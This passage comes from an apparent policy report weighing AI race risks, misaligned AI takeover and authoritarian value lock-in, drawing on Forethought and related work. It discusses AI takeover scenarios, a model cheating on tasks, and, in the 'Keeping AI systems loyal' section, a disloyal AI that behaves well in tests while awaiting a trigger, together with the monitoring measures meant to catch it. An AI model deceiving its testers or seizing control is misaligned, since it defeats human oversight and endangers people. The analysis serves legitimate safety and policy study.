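Shulman and Thornley also argue that strong longtermism would be a bad basis for policy in a democracy. If losing the future is an overwhelming moral loss, almost any sacrifice is worth a tiny reduction in existential risk. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never come out, and voters would soon replace it. Shulman and Thornley estimate that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because it already justifies the most effective measures and each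 further measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease begins to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

Their method can also express the opening choice in dollars. Raising the chance of a global catastrophe by one percentage point would kill about 1.8 million Americans on average. At $7 million per life, that is a cost of about $13 trillion before discounting, borne mostly by people alive now. To accept that risk, a government that cared only about its own citizens would have to believe that a ten-point rise in the chance of a liberal lead was worth at least that much to them. It might be if defeat meant that a foreign government would rule or threaten them for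 decades. But a lead that mainly brought prestige or a larger share of the world market would have to be extremely profitable to justify the risk. The risk would also fall on people who profited less from the lead.

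## Comparing futures under a liberal state, an authoritarian state and misaligned AI

AI systems that seized control would probably build a civilisation of their own, so there are three possible rulers to compare: a liberal state, an authoritarian state and the AI systems themselves. How much of the future's value would be lost under each if it took the lead and locked in its values?

### After an AI takeover

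Longtermists used to worry mostly about events that would kill everyone. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) observed that many now work on dangers that would leave people alive, such as extreme concentration of power. The change puzzled her because, much like the persistence sceptics, she found it hard to see how people could predictably affect the far future except by preventing extinction.

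MacAskill replied in May 2026 that AI safety is about who guides the future, because there will almost certainly be a future to guide. In most cases where AI systems take power from humanity, he expects the human species to survive, and in essentially all of them he expects the AI to spread through space. Even if an engineered disease killed everyone, another species able to build technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable. He therefore put the chance that some event by 2100 will stop life from Earth from ever reaching the stars at less than 1%, and the chance that some event by then will meaningfully change the long-term value of the civilisation that began on Earth at over 50%. The second figure is lower if it covers only events whose effects people can predict, but he thinks the difference is too small to change the conclusion.

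Stopping life from spreading would destroy almost all of the future's value, while a "meaningful" change in that value might be quite small. With MacAskill's probabilities of 1% for the first and 50% for the second, the two concerns are equally large if the average change is 2%, which is a low threshold. But a misaligned AI takeover is one of the events that would change the future's value, so a government can't use these figures to decide whether to worry more about an authoritarian rival or about losing control of its own AI.

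Several readers questioned the claim that people would survive a takeover. One thought there were compelling arguments that extinction was the most likely result. MacAskill answered that he is more than 50% confident, and perhaps 80% or more, that the species will last beyond 2100 if AI does take power from humanity. Present civilisation needs only about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and an AI seeking power would not have to kill everyone to get it. A slight motive among a few AI systems would therefore be enough to keep some people alive. Those systems might be nostalgic, want to run experiments, or have made promises to people who helped them. Another reader expected a takeover to kill either under 5% of people or over 95%, and thought anything in between unlikely. The death toll would matter enormously to anyone alive at the time, but a few survivors with no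 power would make little difference to what happens in other galaxies.

Another reader asked whether the 1% allowed for mirror life (synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or for weapons not yet invented. The question matters because something that destroyed most complex life would also destroy the species that might replace us.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals didn't, there would be a more than 50% chance of another species rebuilding civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years remaining. If none did, he thinks it about 50% likely that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Together these give roughly a 75% chance that another civilisation would replace ours. If the replacement would do as well as humans on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less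 than it first appears. In the earlier example of the government that might skip safety tests, with a 30% chance of lock-in and half the future's value at stake, this would raise the largest acceptable increase in extinction risk from 1.4 to about 6.6 percentage points.

These are guesses about evolution and aliens, and nobody has observed a technological species other than our own. They also don't apply to an AI takeover. AI systems that spread through space would occupy places that later species or aliens might have settled, so if the AI civilisation was worthless, a takeover would be worse than extinction.

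### The worth of an AI civilisation

Present AI systems are less alien than the common stereotype of a misaligned AI, a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Hutchinson points out that language models acquire many human concepts from their training, and that when their goals diverge from ours, the result is often easy to understand, as when a model cheats to complete a task. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 post on the EA Forum, attributes much of the belief that an AI civilisation would be worthless to the paperclip stereotype. In the comments, a critic expected most future beings to exist for reasons other than economic production. If so, we can't assume that a busy AI economy would create many worthwhile lives as a by-product. However, the critic admitted that none of the considerations offered made a clear and strong case for unaligned AI being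 less valuable.

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be a good successor to humanity. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* explains that he thought whether an AI deserves moral consideration and whether its rule would be desirable are related only in subtle ways. An AI, like a human dictator, might be able to suffer, and so deserve kind treatment, and still make terrible use of a galaxy. Christiano imagined simulating whole civilisations to find out which ones would be good successors, but he still concluded that aligned AI was preferable, because people who stay in control can think about it and hand over control later, but probably couldn't take it back.

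People disagree partly about what a great future would look like. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts two views. On the "humanity forever" view, great futures have recognisably human values, and a world run by AI successors might seem empty even if they reflected deeply and did nothing offensive. On the "worthy successor" view, a great future has to be radically different from the present, perhaps even in who lives in it. Someone who holds this view might prefer certain AI civilisations to any human one.

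The economist Robin Hanson has accused people who worry about AI risk of treating AIs as outsiders and of seeking too much control over the values that steer the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2024 essay, finds parts of this criticism implausible but thinks Hanson has identified a real discomfort. The discomfort grows if we apply the same standard to people. If small differences in values are enough to ruin a future run by AI, it is unclear why they wouldn't also ruin one run by a foreign government, or by a neighbour with a different religion.

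Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, distinguishes three possibilities for how moral views might develop under good conditions. Beings who start with different preferences might hardly converge at all, humans might mostly agree with one another but not with AIs or aliens, or a fairly large fraction of humans, AIs and aliens might come to agree. The common belief that almost any human government would be far better than misaligned AI fits best if only humans converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse find human-only convergence the least plausible of the three, because shared human preferences are too vague to lead different people to exactly the same ideal. If there is almost no convergence, a future shaped by a foreign government might be nearly as disappointing as one shaped by a misaligned AI, though either might eventually go well if convergence is broad.

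But this reasoning leaves out an important difference between people and machines. Human rulers are conscious and usually want other people around, while nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would contain anyone who could feel anything. That seems a good reason to value the average AI civilisation below the average human one, though not at exactly zero. If an AI civilisation were worth half as much as a liberal future, the acceptable rise in the skipped-tests example would increase from 1.4 to about 3.0 percentage points. If it filled space with suffering workers and was half as bad as a liberal future is good, the acceptable rise would instead fall to 0.9 points.

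### Life under a permanent authoritarian government

The authoritarian state that most people have in mind is China under the Communist Party. A utilitarian who gives no weight to democracy or rights for their own sake could make a surprisingly hopeful case about its rule. The Chinese government's treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans is terrible for the people it harms. But if trillions of people live in the far future, almost all of them would probably belong to the majority culture, because the government would have assimilated the minorities or left them out of space settlement. Persecution in this century would then account for very little of the total suffering or happiness.

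Censorship might also ease. Governments police what people say partly because they fear losing power, and a government with superintelligent AI might have nothing to fear. If small drones could stop any violent uprising, rulers could safely let people protest. AI might also plan an economy well enough to avoid disasters like Mao's Great Leap Forward. On these assumptions, average welfare could be fairly high, and authoritarian lock-in might be much less bad than most people in democracies imagine.

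But these assumptions are doubtful. Past dictators have rarely relaxed their control once secure, and the freedom to complain is worth less if complaints can't change anything. It is also little reassurance that persecution will matter less once it has succeeded.

A ruler who cannot be overthrown also has less reason to share power and money. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib describe a model in which the poor threaten to revolt and the rich respond by promising to tax themselves. The poor don't believe the promise, since the rich could break it once the danger had passed, so the rich make it credible by giving them the vote. If revolt became impossible, this motive for sharing would disappear. Goldstein and Salib doubt that it will become impossible, because new technology may arm citizens as well as states, and AI agents may make demands of their own. If they are right, an authoritarian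 government would have a reason to share, but also a reason to keep censoring people.

Rulers might instead change what people want. Forethought suggests that a dictator who could design the next generation's preferences would not need to monitor it, because everyone would sincerely support the regime. If happiness is all that matters, this world could be almost as good as a free one. If it also matters that people choose their own lives, the loss could be very large even if nobody complained.

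A world whose inhabitants are content could still fall far short of what was possible. Over the last few centuries, people in many countries have extended their moral concern to peasants, women, ethnic minorities and, to a lesser extent, animals. Most future minds may be digital, so a mistake about how to treat them could affect far more lives than the past mistreatment of all these groups. A society with one official ideology seems less likely to notice such a mistake.

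MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and that, if it does, the future will be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing the whole risk of catastrophe would then add only 2% of the best feasible future's value (20% times 10%), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% times 90%). Nobody knows how to make every surviving future that good, and MacAskill regards this as the strongest objection to his view. But on his figures, a world can be pleasant by present standards and still have lost most of its potential value. The loss from authoritarian rule, d, is measured against what a liberal state would achieve, not against the best feasible future. If a liberal state would achieve 10% of the best feasible value and an authoritarian state 5%, d is one half.

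However, liberal countries may not reliably protect moral progress. They run factory farms. The belief that some people deserve to suffer forever is part of Western religious history, although a survey discussed later found somewhat more support for eternal punishment in China than in the United States. A liberal order might also let private groups found space colonies with huge amounts of computing power and their own cruel rules. Whether people can criticise and replace their rulers matters more than whether their culture is Chinese or Western. Taiwan, for example, has a largely Chinese heritage and a thriving democracy.

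### Correcting mistakes

Goldstein and Salib think longtermists spend too much time imagining ideal futures and too little on the institutions that might lead to good ones. They defend "long-term liberalism", under which markets and democratic government continue into the age of advanced AI and space settlement. Democracy can work even if voters don't know the best policy, as long as they notice when things are going badly and vote the government out. Goldstein and Salib expect this to matter more in the far future, because people will know less about which policies are best and a dictator who never dies could keep a bad policy forever.

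The ability to correct mistakes could give a liberal state a very large advantage over long periods. Suppose a society begins with a serious injustice and has a 10% chance each century of ending it. The injustice will last 1,000 years on average, which is terrible but a tiny part of a billion-year future. Under a government that never corrects itself, the injustice will last as long as civilisation does. A liberal state could therefore produce a better future than an authoritarian state that starts out with better values. But this holds only if the liberal state preserves its ability to change course and doesn't lock in whatever its citizens believe when AI arrives.

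Goldstein and Salib also use a theory about how leaders pay for support. Suppose a leader has $1,000 to spend and could either hand it out or build a road worth $5 to each citizen. If ten generals keep the leader in power, the leader can give each of them $100 and will ignore the road. If the leader needs a thousand voters, handing out the money gives each of them only $1, so the road wins more support. So the number of people a leader has to please may matter more to ordinary citizens than how kind the leader is.

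Goldstein and Salib are less worried than MacAskill that people will avoid moral arguments they don't want to hear. A group that cuts itself off from outsiders gives up trade and influence, while one that tries to spread its views has to talk to people who may change its mind. They admit that this leads to progress only if open debate favours true ideas over merely catchy ones. The argument also depends on isolated groups falling behind their competitors, and a government that ruled everyone would have no competitors.

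A self-correcting society has better prospects than a rigid one, but elections correct only the mistakes that voters notice and care about, and some of the largest moral mistakes might not be among them. Forethought points out that humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't strike or protest. Companies might also design digital workers never to complain, even if their servitude was bad. Those without a vote need someone to speak for them. Goldstein and Salib reply that markets can increase welfare even if people are selfish and moral progress stops. But they measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer, and they concede that lock-in would be more worrying if pleasure, friendship or art matters in its own right. They also expect that admitting AIs to political life will require new rules, since an AI that could copy itself might cast any number of votes.

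### What rich rulers would want

Today's billionaires offer a rough test of the earlier argument that very rich rulers would spend most of their wealth on doing good. According to Forethought, billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a return of 5% after inflation, they could spend $800 billion a year without becoming poorer, but they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. The comparison is weak, because owning a galaxy might change people more than owning a company does, but it provides no sign that generosity grows quickly with wealth.

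Even a generous ruler needs to find out what is worth doing. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with some readers of early drafts of *Convergence and Compromise*, who thought that a global dictator would probably manage this with good advice and then create an excellent world. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is fundamentally wrong. A dictator with superintelligent advisers could do the same. Most people also aren't eager to act on what they would believe after a million years of reflection. Someone may suspect that, on full reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, and still buy their partner a birthday present.

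MacAskill and Moorhouse also give philosophical reasons to doubt that people's values will converge. If there are objective moral truths, the correct view may strike most people as strange, so a ruler could learn it and have no wish to follow it. If there are no such truths, people who start from different values have little reason to converge. Even two utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. Present agreement is weak evidence of later agreement. Almost everyone favours health and wealth, but these help with nearly any goal. Small differences in values could also lead to large disagreements later, just as two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

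These are good reasons to doubt that a dictator's future would be nearly as good as any other. They also cast doubt on whether liberal societies will find the best future, so they lower the estimated value of both. MacAskill once thought that the future would achieve less than 1% of its potential if humanity survived. After considering these arguments and the possibility of compromise, he now says 5% to 10%. Much of his remaining optimism comes from the idea that people who never agree might still strike bargains.

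### Moral trade and threats

In a moral trade, people with different values each do something the other cares about. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. The gains could be much larger in space. If most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia and a minority wants as much total happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups would think the result nearly perfect. Groups might also share resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

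Suppose one person in a thousand would, on reflection, find the right moral view and act on it. A society in which billions of people hold some power contains millions of these people, who could trade for good treatment of digital minds if the majority had to give up little. A ruling council of ten has only about a 1% chance of containing one. This seems to be the best argument for a large d. Liberal societies may be no wiser on average, but they give minorities something to bargain with. They can also fail to use this advantage, for example if the majority bans things that it doesn't value but a minority values greatly.

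However, trade helps least when two groups both want as much as possible of the same thing. If Annie and Bob each want to devote the universe to worship, but of different gods, neither has much to offer the other. Each might gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. People with fairly similar ideals can therefore have less to gain from trade than people with little in common.

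A world with many powerful groups also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could promise to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob pays her. Bob would be worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gave in. MacAskill and Moorhouse have not studied threats in detail, but they think carrying out even a few could destroy most of the future's value, because bad things may outweigh good ones. They aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

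A ruler with no rivals would have nobody to extort, so a divided world without good laws could be worse than a mild dictatorship. A liberal state's advantage therefore depends on enforcing rules against extortion as well as tolerating different views.

### Futures worse than extinction

For d to be greater than 1, as in the third line of the earlier table, a ruler would have to create vast suffering. A cruel ruler might want victims, and a fanatical one might think that unbelievers or defeated enemies deserved endless punishment. An indifferent ruler might use digital workers that suffer if they are slightly cheaper than workers that don't. Having human values doesn't guarantee that a ruler will be kind. Dale and Saad observe in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that some of the humans whose preferences AI might serve are sociopaths and sadists.

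Democracies have elected cruel leaders too, but a leader's personality matters more in a dictatorship, because nobody can refuse an order or vote the leader out. Violent struggles for power may also favour people who don't mind hurting others. Such a person could harm over a billion people by leading today's largest country, and could create any number of new victims by leading a civilisation that makes digital minds.

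In draft work that he mentions in a note, MacAskill estimates that suffering should count about four to ten times as much as happiness once we allow for uncertainty between moral theories. The table shows the share of resources a ruler would have to devote to creating suffering to cancel out the happiness created with the rest. Any larger share would make the future bad overall. The table is a simple illustration made up for this comparison, and its last column assumes that the other resources produce only a tenth as much happiness as they could.

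| Weight of suffering relative to happiness | If the rest is used as well as possible | If the rest is used a tenth as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% |

A regime could therefore treat 98% of its subjects pleasantly and still create a future worse than extinction, if it made the other 2% suffer as intensely as possible and suffering counts ten times as much. This does not make such a regime likely. MacAskill expects people to miss chances to do good more often than they create terrible things, and he suspects, though he is far from certain, that trying to improve good futures is generally a higher priority. But unlikely cases can raise the average d a great deal, as they did for the government's advisers earlier. If d is 0.3 in 95% of authoritarian futures and 5 in the rest (each as bad as four liberal futures are good), the average is 0.535, and the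 unlikely cases contribute nearly half of it.

Misaligned AI could also cause vast suffering, and Hutchinson thinks the strongest arguments for taking such suffering seriously have more to do with AI alignment than with people holding power. A misaligned AI might create beings that suffer because suffering helped them learn or work, and it would have no sympathy to restrain it. Fear of the worst futures is therefore a reason to avoid both tyranny and haste. It favours racing only if a cruel human ruler is more likely to cause vast suffering than an AI that nobody controls. One of Hutchinson's readers suggests that a dictator who relied on AI to stay in power might give it so much control that it took over.

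### Whether a liberal leader would stay liberal

These comparisons concern the values that a ruler locks in, which may not be the values of the state that first built the AI. People who seize power today need soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI could remove this obstacle. Forethought describes a state whose military and police robots all obey a constitution and stop anyone from violating it or building robots that would. If a president or the head of an AI company made the robots loyal to one person instead, the robots would protect that person just as well. Elections and courts might continue for a while, but nobody could force the ruler to abide by them.

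A country could go through this change quickly. Hutchinson notes that AI is improving moderately fast, which may give ambitious people enough time to plan how to control superintelligence but governments too little time to stop them. She also thinks that American institutions are in a worse state than people might have expected at this point. The federal government seems to respect the separation of powers less, and its opposition to safety laws could let company executives gather unusual power. These are only her impressions, but they concern the liberal state most likely to lead in AI.

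Goldstein and Salib are more confident, because they see no obvious path from advanced AI in a democracy to a single dominant institution. Elections, individual rights and the separation of powers exist partly to prevent one. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, warns that governments will neglect their citizens once taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages. It compares them to oil states, which can ignore the public because they own the oil. Goldstein and Salib reply that a government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners to pay, and voters could still demand a share. However, they acknowledge that democracy might work very differently if the government owned one dominant AI system than if many people owned good ones. A national project to win the AI race could easily produce a single government-owned system.

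Authoritarian states can change as well. Taiwan was a one-party dictatorship for decades before it became a democracy. Before lock-in, a Chinese leader with no rivals to fear might permit more freedom, or a successor might.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these changes could matter. Suppose that lock-in will happen, and that before it does, a leading liberal state has a 20% chance of turning authoritarian and a leading authoritarian state has a 10% chance of turning liberal. If the chance of a liberal lead is 60%, the chance of locking in authoritarian values is 48% (12% from a liberal state that changed and 36% from an authoritarian one that didn't). Raising the chance of a liberal lead by ten points, to 70%, lowers the chance of authoritarian lock-in by only seven points, to 41%. If the effort to win also raises the liberal state's chance of turning authoritarian from 20%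 to 30%, the chance of authoritarian lock-in goes back up to 48%.

A government that skipped a year of safety tests might leave its courts, press and elections unchanged. A government that put all AI development into a secret project under one official might gain the same ten points but lose the whole benefit, even if the risk of catastrophe did not rise.

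## Technical and historical evidence on whether a leader's values could last

So far this report has assumed a value for L, the probability that the leading state's values are locked in. To make its values permanent, a government would first have to turn a lead in AI into dominance, or at least a secure hold on its own territory. Then it would need machines that kept enforcing its values. It would also have to withstand the wars, revolts and changes of mind that have ended almost every government in history.

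### From a lead in AI to dominance

A country that led in AI might come to dominate through economic growth alone, without attacking other countries or breaking international norms. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), and describes his conclusions as speculative and lightly held.

If all economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. AGI might break this pattern, because a country could use its output to build more computers and robots, whose labour would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson represents this with an equation:

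Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k is the strength of the feedback from output to growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts with an output of 1 and another with 0.5, and k is 0.02 per year. The larger economy is six times the size of the smaller one after 40 years and 26 times after 48 years. The equation can't hold for long, since it makes the larger economy infinite after 50 years, but growth might follow something like it until the economy reached physical limits. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

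Trade makes it harder for a country to pull ahead economically. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if it tried to grow alone, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. A Chinese-led bloc would first have to increase its share a great deal.

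No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. But if output were doubling every year, a government might accept a few months of losses for lasting dominance, or it might withdraw from trade gradually.

Davidson is most worried by the objection that other countries can copy new technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by adopting and improving on American training methods. Much of the manufacturing after AGI would probably also happen outside the leading country, because most factories and workers are already elsewhere. American AI systems might teach German workers to build advanced robots, but those robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. American companies would compete to sell this help, and their government would have to stop them.

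A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, responding to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects leaks to decline sharply once AI systems replace the human researchers, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. That seems right about secrets inside the laboratory, but competitors can still train on the outputs of models on sale.

Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks this would most likely happen through the United States and its allies extending their limits on chip exports to authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in a coup might also manage it, because it could use obedient AI to run the government and block sales abroad. He deliberately leaves out military responses,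 though rivals that expected to end up with 1% of world output would have a strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader while they still could.

### Preserving a set of values

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) is by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who also co-wrote the cost-benefit analysis of catastrophe. They think a dominant government or coalition could make its values last for millions of years, provided that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They don't assume that AI would be superintelligent or that lock-in would be possible as soon as AGI arrived.

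The government would first need an exact record of its values, and writing leaves too much out. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a technology invented long after they died. With AGI, the government could store a whole mind instead. It might copy a human brain into a computer, if that becomes possible, or have an AI spend a long time learning how the founders would judge many kinds of difficult cases. Later officials could then consult the stored mind about cases nobody had foreseen.

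Digital records can also avoid the small errors that build up when people copy things by hand. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the majority value for each digit. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of nine is wrong about once in 80 million. The same method works for calculations if several machines carry out each step and pass on the most common answer. A calculation that would take w steps without error correction then requires a number of steps proportional to w log w, which is manageable even when w is enormous.

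Keeping multiple copies works only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the government would have to keep copies in many places and replace any that it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

### Keeping AI systems loyal

The government would also need AI systems whose goal was to carry out the recorded values. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant government would have an easier alignment problem than companies in a race. It could use AI no more capable than people and spend years studying each system, because it could stop anyone from deploying a faster or cheaper one. The AI's values also wouldn't have to match the ruler's perfectly, since a ruler might reasonably prefer an AI that shared most of those values to a long line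 of human successors who might share fewer and fewer.

A loyal AI system could still change as it learned. People's values seem to be a tangle of habits and intuitions, which new experiences sometimes alter. If AI systems are similar, one that had governed for a thousand years might no longer have the values it was built with. The government could guard against this by keeping an unchanged copy of the original and running it for important decisions. It might run many copies, give each one the evidence in a different order, and let them argue. It could also reset ordinary systems often, test them in simulated emergencies, and have less experienced systems check the work of more experienced ones.

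These safeguards could miss a disloyal system that behaves well in every test and waits for a signal the testers couldn't produce, such as the solution to a mathematical problem that is very hard to solve but easy to check. To catch it, the government would need tools for reading the system's intentions directly, and researchers don't know how good such tools will become. Finnveden and colleagues think a government willing to spend heavily on them would more likely than not get adequate ones.

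A government that feared change enough could stop its AI systems from considering anything that might change their values. It could ban philosophy, or halt new technology so that no unfamiliar dilemmas came up. Even an incoherent set of values could last this way, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence. But if the government halted technology too early, it might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

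Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about loyalty than about storage or defence. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. The difficulty of alignment matters less for L than it first appears, though, because L applies only to futures that avoid catastrophe. If AI systems are very hard to control, the likely result is a misaligned takeover, which is already included in p, the probability of catastrophe. In most futures that have AGI and avoid catastrophe, people will have learned to control it reasonably well.

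### Surviving disasters and enemies

Natural disasters seem to be the easiest threat to survive. Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. At that rate, the expected wait for one is about a million years. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are dangerous mostly because their dust blocks sunlight and kills crops, so an AI civilisation, which could run on nuclear power, should be even safer.

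Human enemies could be harder to deal with. In the extreme case, the government could assign one AI to watch each person at all times. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together could do roughly as much computation as a human brain. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, far more than any state could pay for a whole population. But the price of computation has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the cost would fall to about $2,400 a year after 20 years, and AGI might also make the government much richer.

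Such close surveillance might be unnecessary. If the government's army, police and power stations ran on loyal AI, it would mainly need to stop people from building powerful weapons or founding a rival civilisation in space. The main uncertainty is computer security, because a government that relied on centralised machines could be more vulnerable to a single attack.

All this assumes that the government has no serious rival on Earth when it starts. If so, Finnveden and colleagues are confident that values could last for millions of years. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, unless the civilisation meets powerful aliens, and they would give it at least a 20% chance. They are describing what a determined government could do, and don't estimate how many governments would try. They also allow that most people might refuse to build an institution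 they could never change, or might end up with similar values after enough thought.

### Why past governments fell

Past governments have been far less durable. The table lists four causes of this that Finnveden and colleagues discuss, and the conditions under which each might disappear.

| Cause of instability | Past example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | A world government, or dominance over every rival |
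| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | A cure for ageing, or AI systems that don't age |
| Technological and social change | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | Having no major inventions left to make, or a lead too large for any invention to overturn |
| Internal revolt | Soldiers launched coups or chose not to stop them | Loyal AI in essential jobs, and overwhelming force |

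Death may be less of an obstacle to preserving a leader's values than people assume. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that the problem of succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, because most lose power before they would die of old age.

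*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, provides better data on what happens to such governments. They identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime as a set of formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and whose interests count. Iran, for example, has had two autocratic regimes since 1925, under the shahs and then under the clerics, with no democracy in between.

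The median regime lasted 14 years. Regimes run by the military or by one unconstrained ruler lasted a median of eight years. Each year, about 13% of military regimes and 2% of monarchies collapsed. If those rates stayed constant, a monarchy would have about a 13% chance of lasting a century, and a military regime would have about one chance in a million. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse almost 30,000 times lower than a monarchy's.

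Autocracy often outlasts individual autocratic regimes. More than half of the regimes that collapsed gave way to another autocracy. The median unbroken period of autocratic rule was 23 or 28 years, depending on how researchers define democracy. These longer figures are more relevant to concerns about losing free government, while the 14-year figure is more relevant to concerns about a particular ideology.

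Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to coups, uprisings, rebels or foreign armies gave way to democracy, compared with almost three-quarters of those that ended when insiders changed the rules or the government lost an election and left. These figures aren't adjusted for differences between the countries. Still, they suggest that loyal AI systems wouldn't close off every route to democracy. Such systems could prevent many of the violent endings, but they wouldn't stop rulers from deciding to give up power, which is how most military regimes ended and how autocracies have most often become democracies. A ruler with no enemies to fear might be more willing to do this, or might see no reason to.

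Rulers have reasons to hold on to power. Among personalist dictators, who govern with few constraints from a party or an army, 69% of those who lost office were exiled, imprisoned or killed. When an autocratic regime fell to another autocracy, only 27% of its leaders avoided all three, compared with 60% when democracy followed. A dictator who had seen predecessors shot might install loyal robots just to stay alive, without any plan for the distant future.

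The data can't show how often a government with advanced AI would fail, because none of the 280 regimes had it. They are most useful for the period before lock-in, when a leading state still depends on ordinary soldiers, officials and party members. China's Communist Party, in power since 1949, has already outlasted the typical regime by several decades, so its yearly risk of losing power is probably lower than the median suggests.

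### Whether the winner's system spreads

A leading state might also shape the world by example and pressure, without ruling it. Seva Gunitsky's *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) finds strong statistical support for the idea that the sudden rise or fall of great powers produced waves of democracy, fascism and communism in other countries during the twentieth century, even after allowing for conditions inside each country and the influence of neighbours.

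He describes three ways a rising power spreads its own kind of government. The power may impose it by force, as the Soviet Union did in eastern Europe after 1945. It may use trade and aid, as the United States did with the Marshall Plan. Or other countries may copy its government because it seems to work. Many Europeans admired the American system after the First World War, and in the 1930s Germany's economic recovery made fascism look more effective than democracy, which people associated with the Depression.

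Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*, raise several doubts about *Aftershocks*, Gunitsky's later book on the same theory. Kyle Lascurettes points out that Germany never overtook the United States in power during the 1930s, so the fascist wave may have depended more on reputation than on dominance. David Edelstein asks whether cause and effect sometimes run the other way. The Soviet Union collapsed partly because of internal problems, so political change inside one country helped cause the shift in power that Gunitsky uses to explain political change in others. He also doubts that a pattern from a century of world wars will necessarily continue.

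In a working paper, Gunitsky writes that waves of democracy inevitably suffer partial or total reversal. Countries that adopt a new system under pressure, or in the excitement of the moment, often lack the institutions to sustain it. Even the American victory in the Cold War only partly spread democracy. Geddes and colleagues count 22 new states that emerged from the collapse of communism. Twelve became democracies immediately, though two of these soon failed. Nine became autocracies, of which three later democratised.

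If AI changed nothing else, this record would suggest that the leading state matters a great deal for a few decades and much less after that. With AI, however, the leader's influence might not fade. If dozens of countries copied its system while it was most admired, and each put machines in charge of enforcing it, people who later became disappointed with the system might be unable to reverse that choice, as earlier generations could have.

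### Lasting influence without a world government

Values could also last in a world that nobody rules. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which means that history could easily have gone another way and that the effects of the path taken last for a large share of civilisation's lifetime. The term also covers a ruler who could change course at any time but never does. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still ends up in one slot.

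Some of his mechanisms involve copying or editing minds. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People may also become able to edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot might make their faith permanent, and a party member might do the same with a political creed to prove their loyalty. No later argument could change their minds, even if they held power for a very long time.

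Agreements between states could last as well. Two governments might build their armies' AI systems to obey the same treaty and check each other's systems. The treaty would then bind both even if neither dominated the other. This could prevent wars, but it could also bind both countries forever to a compromise made in a hurry this century.

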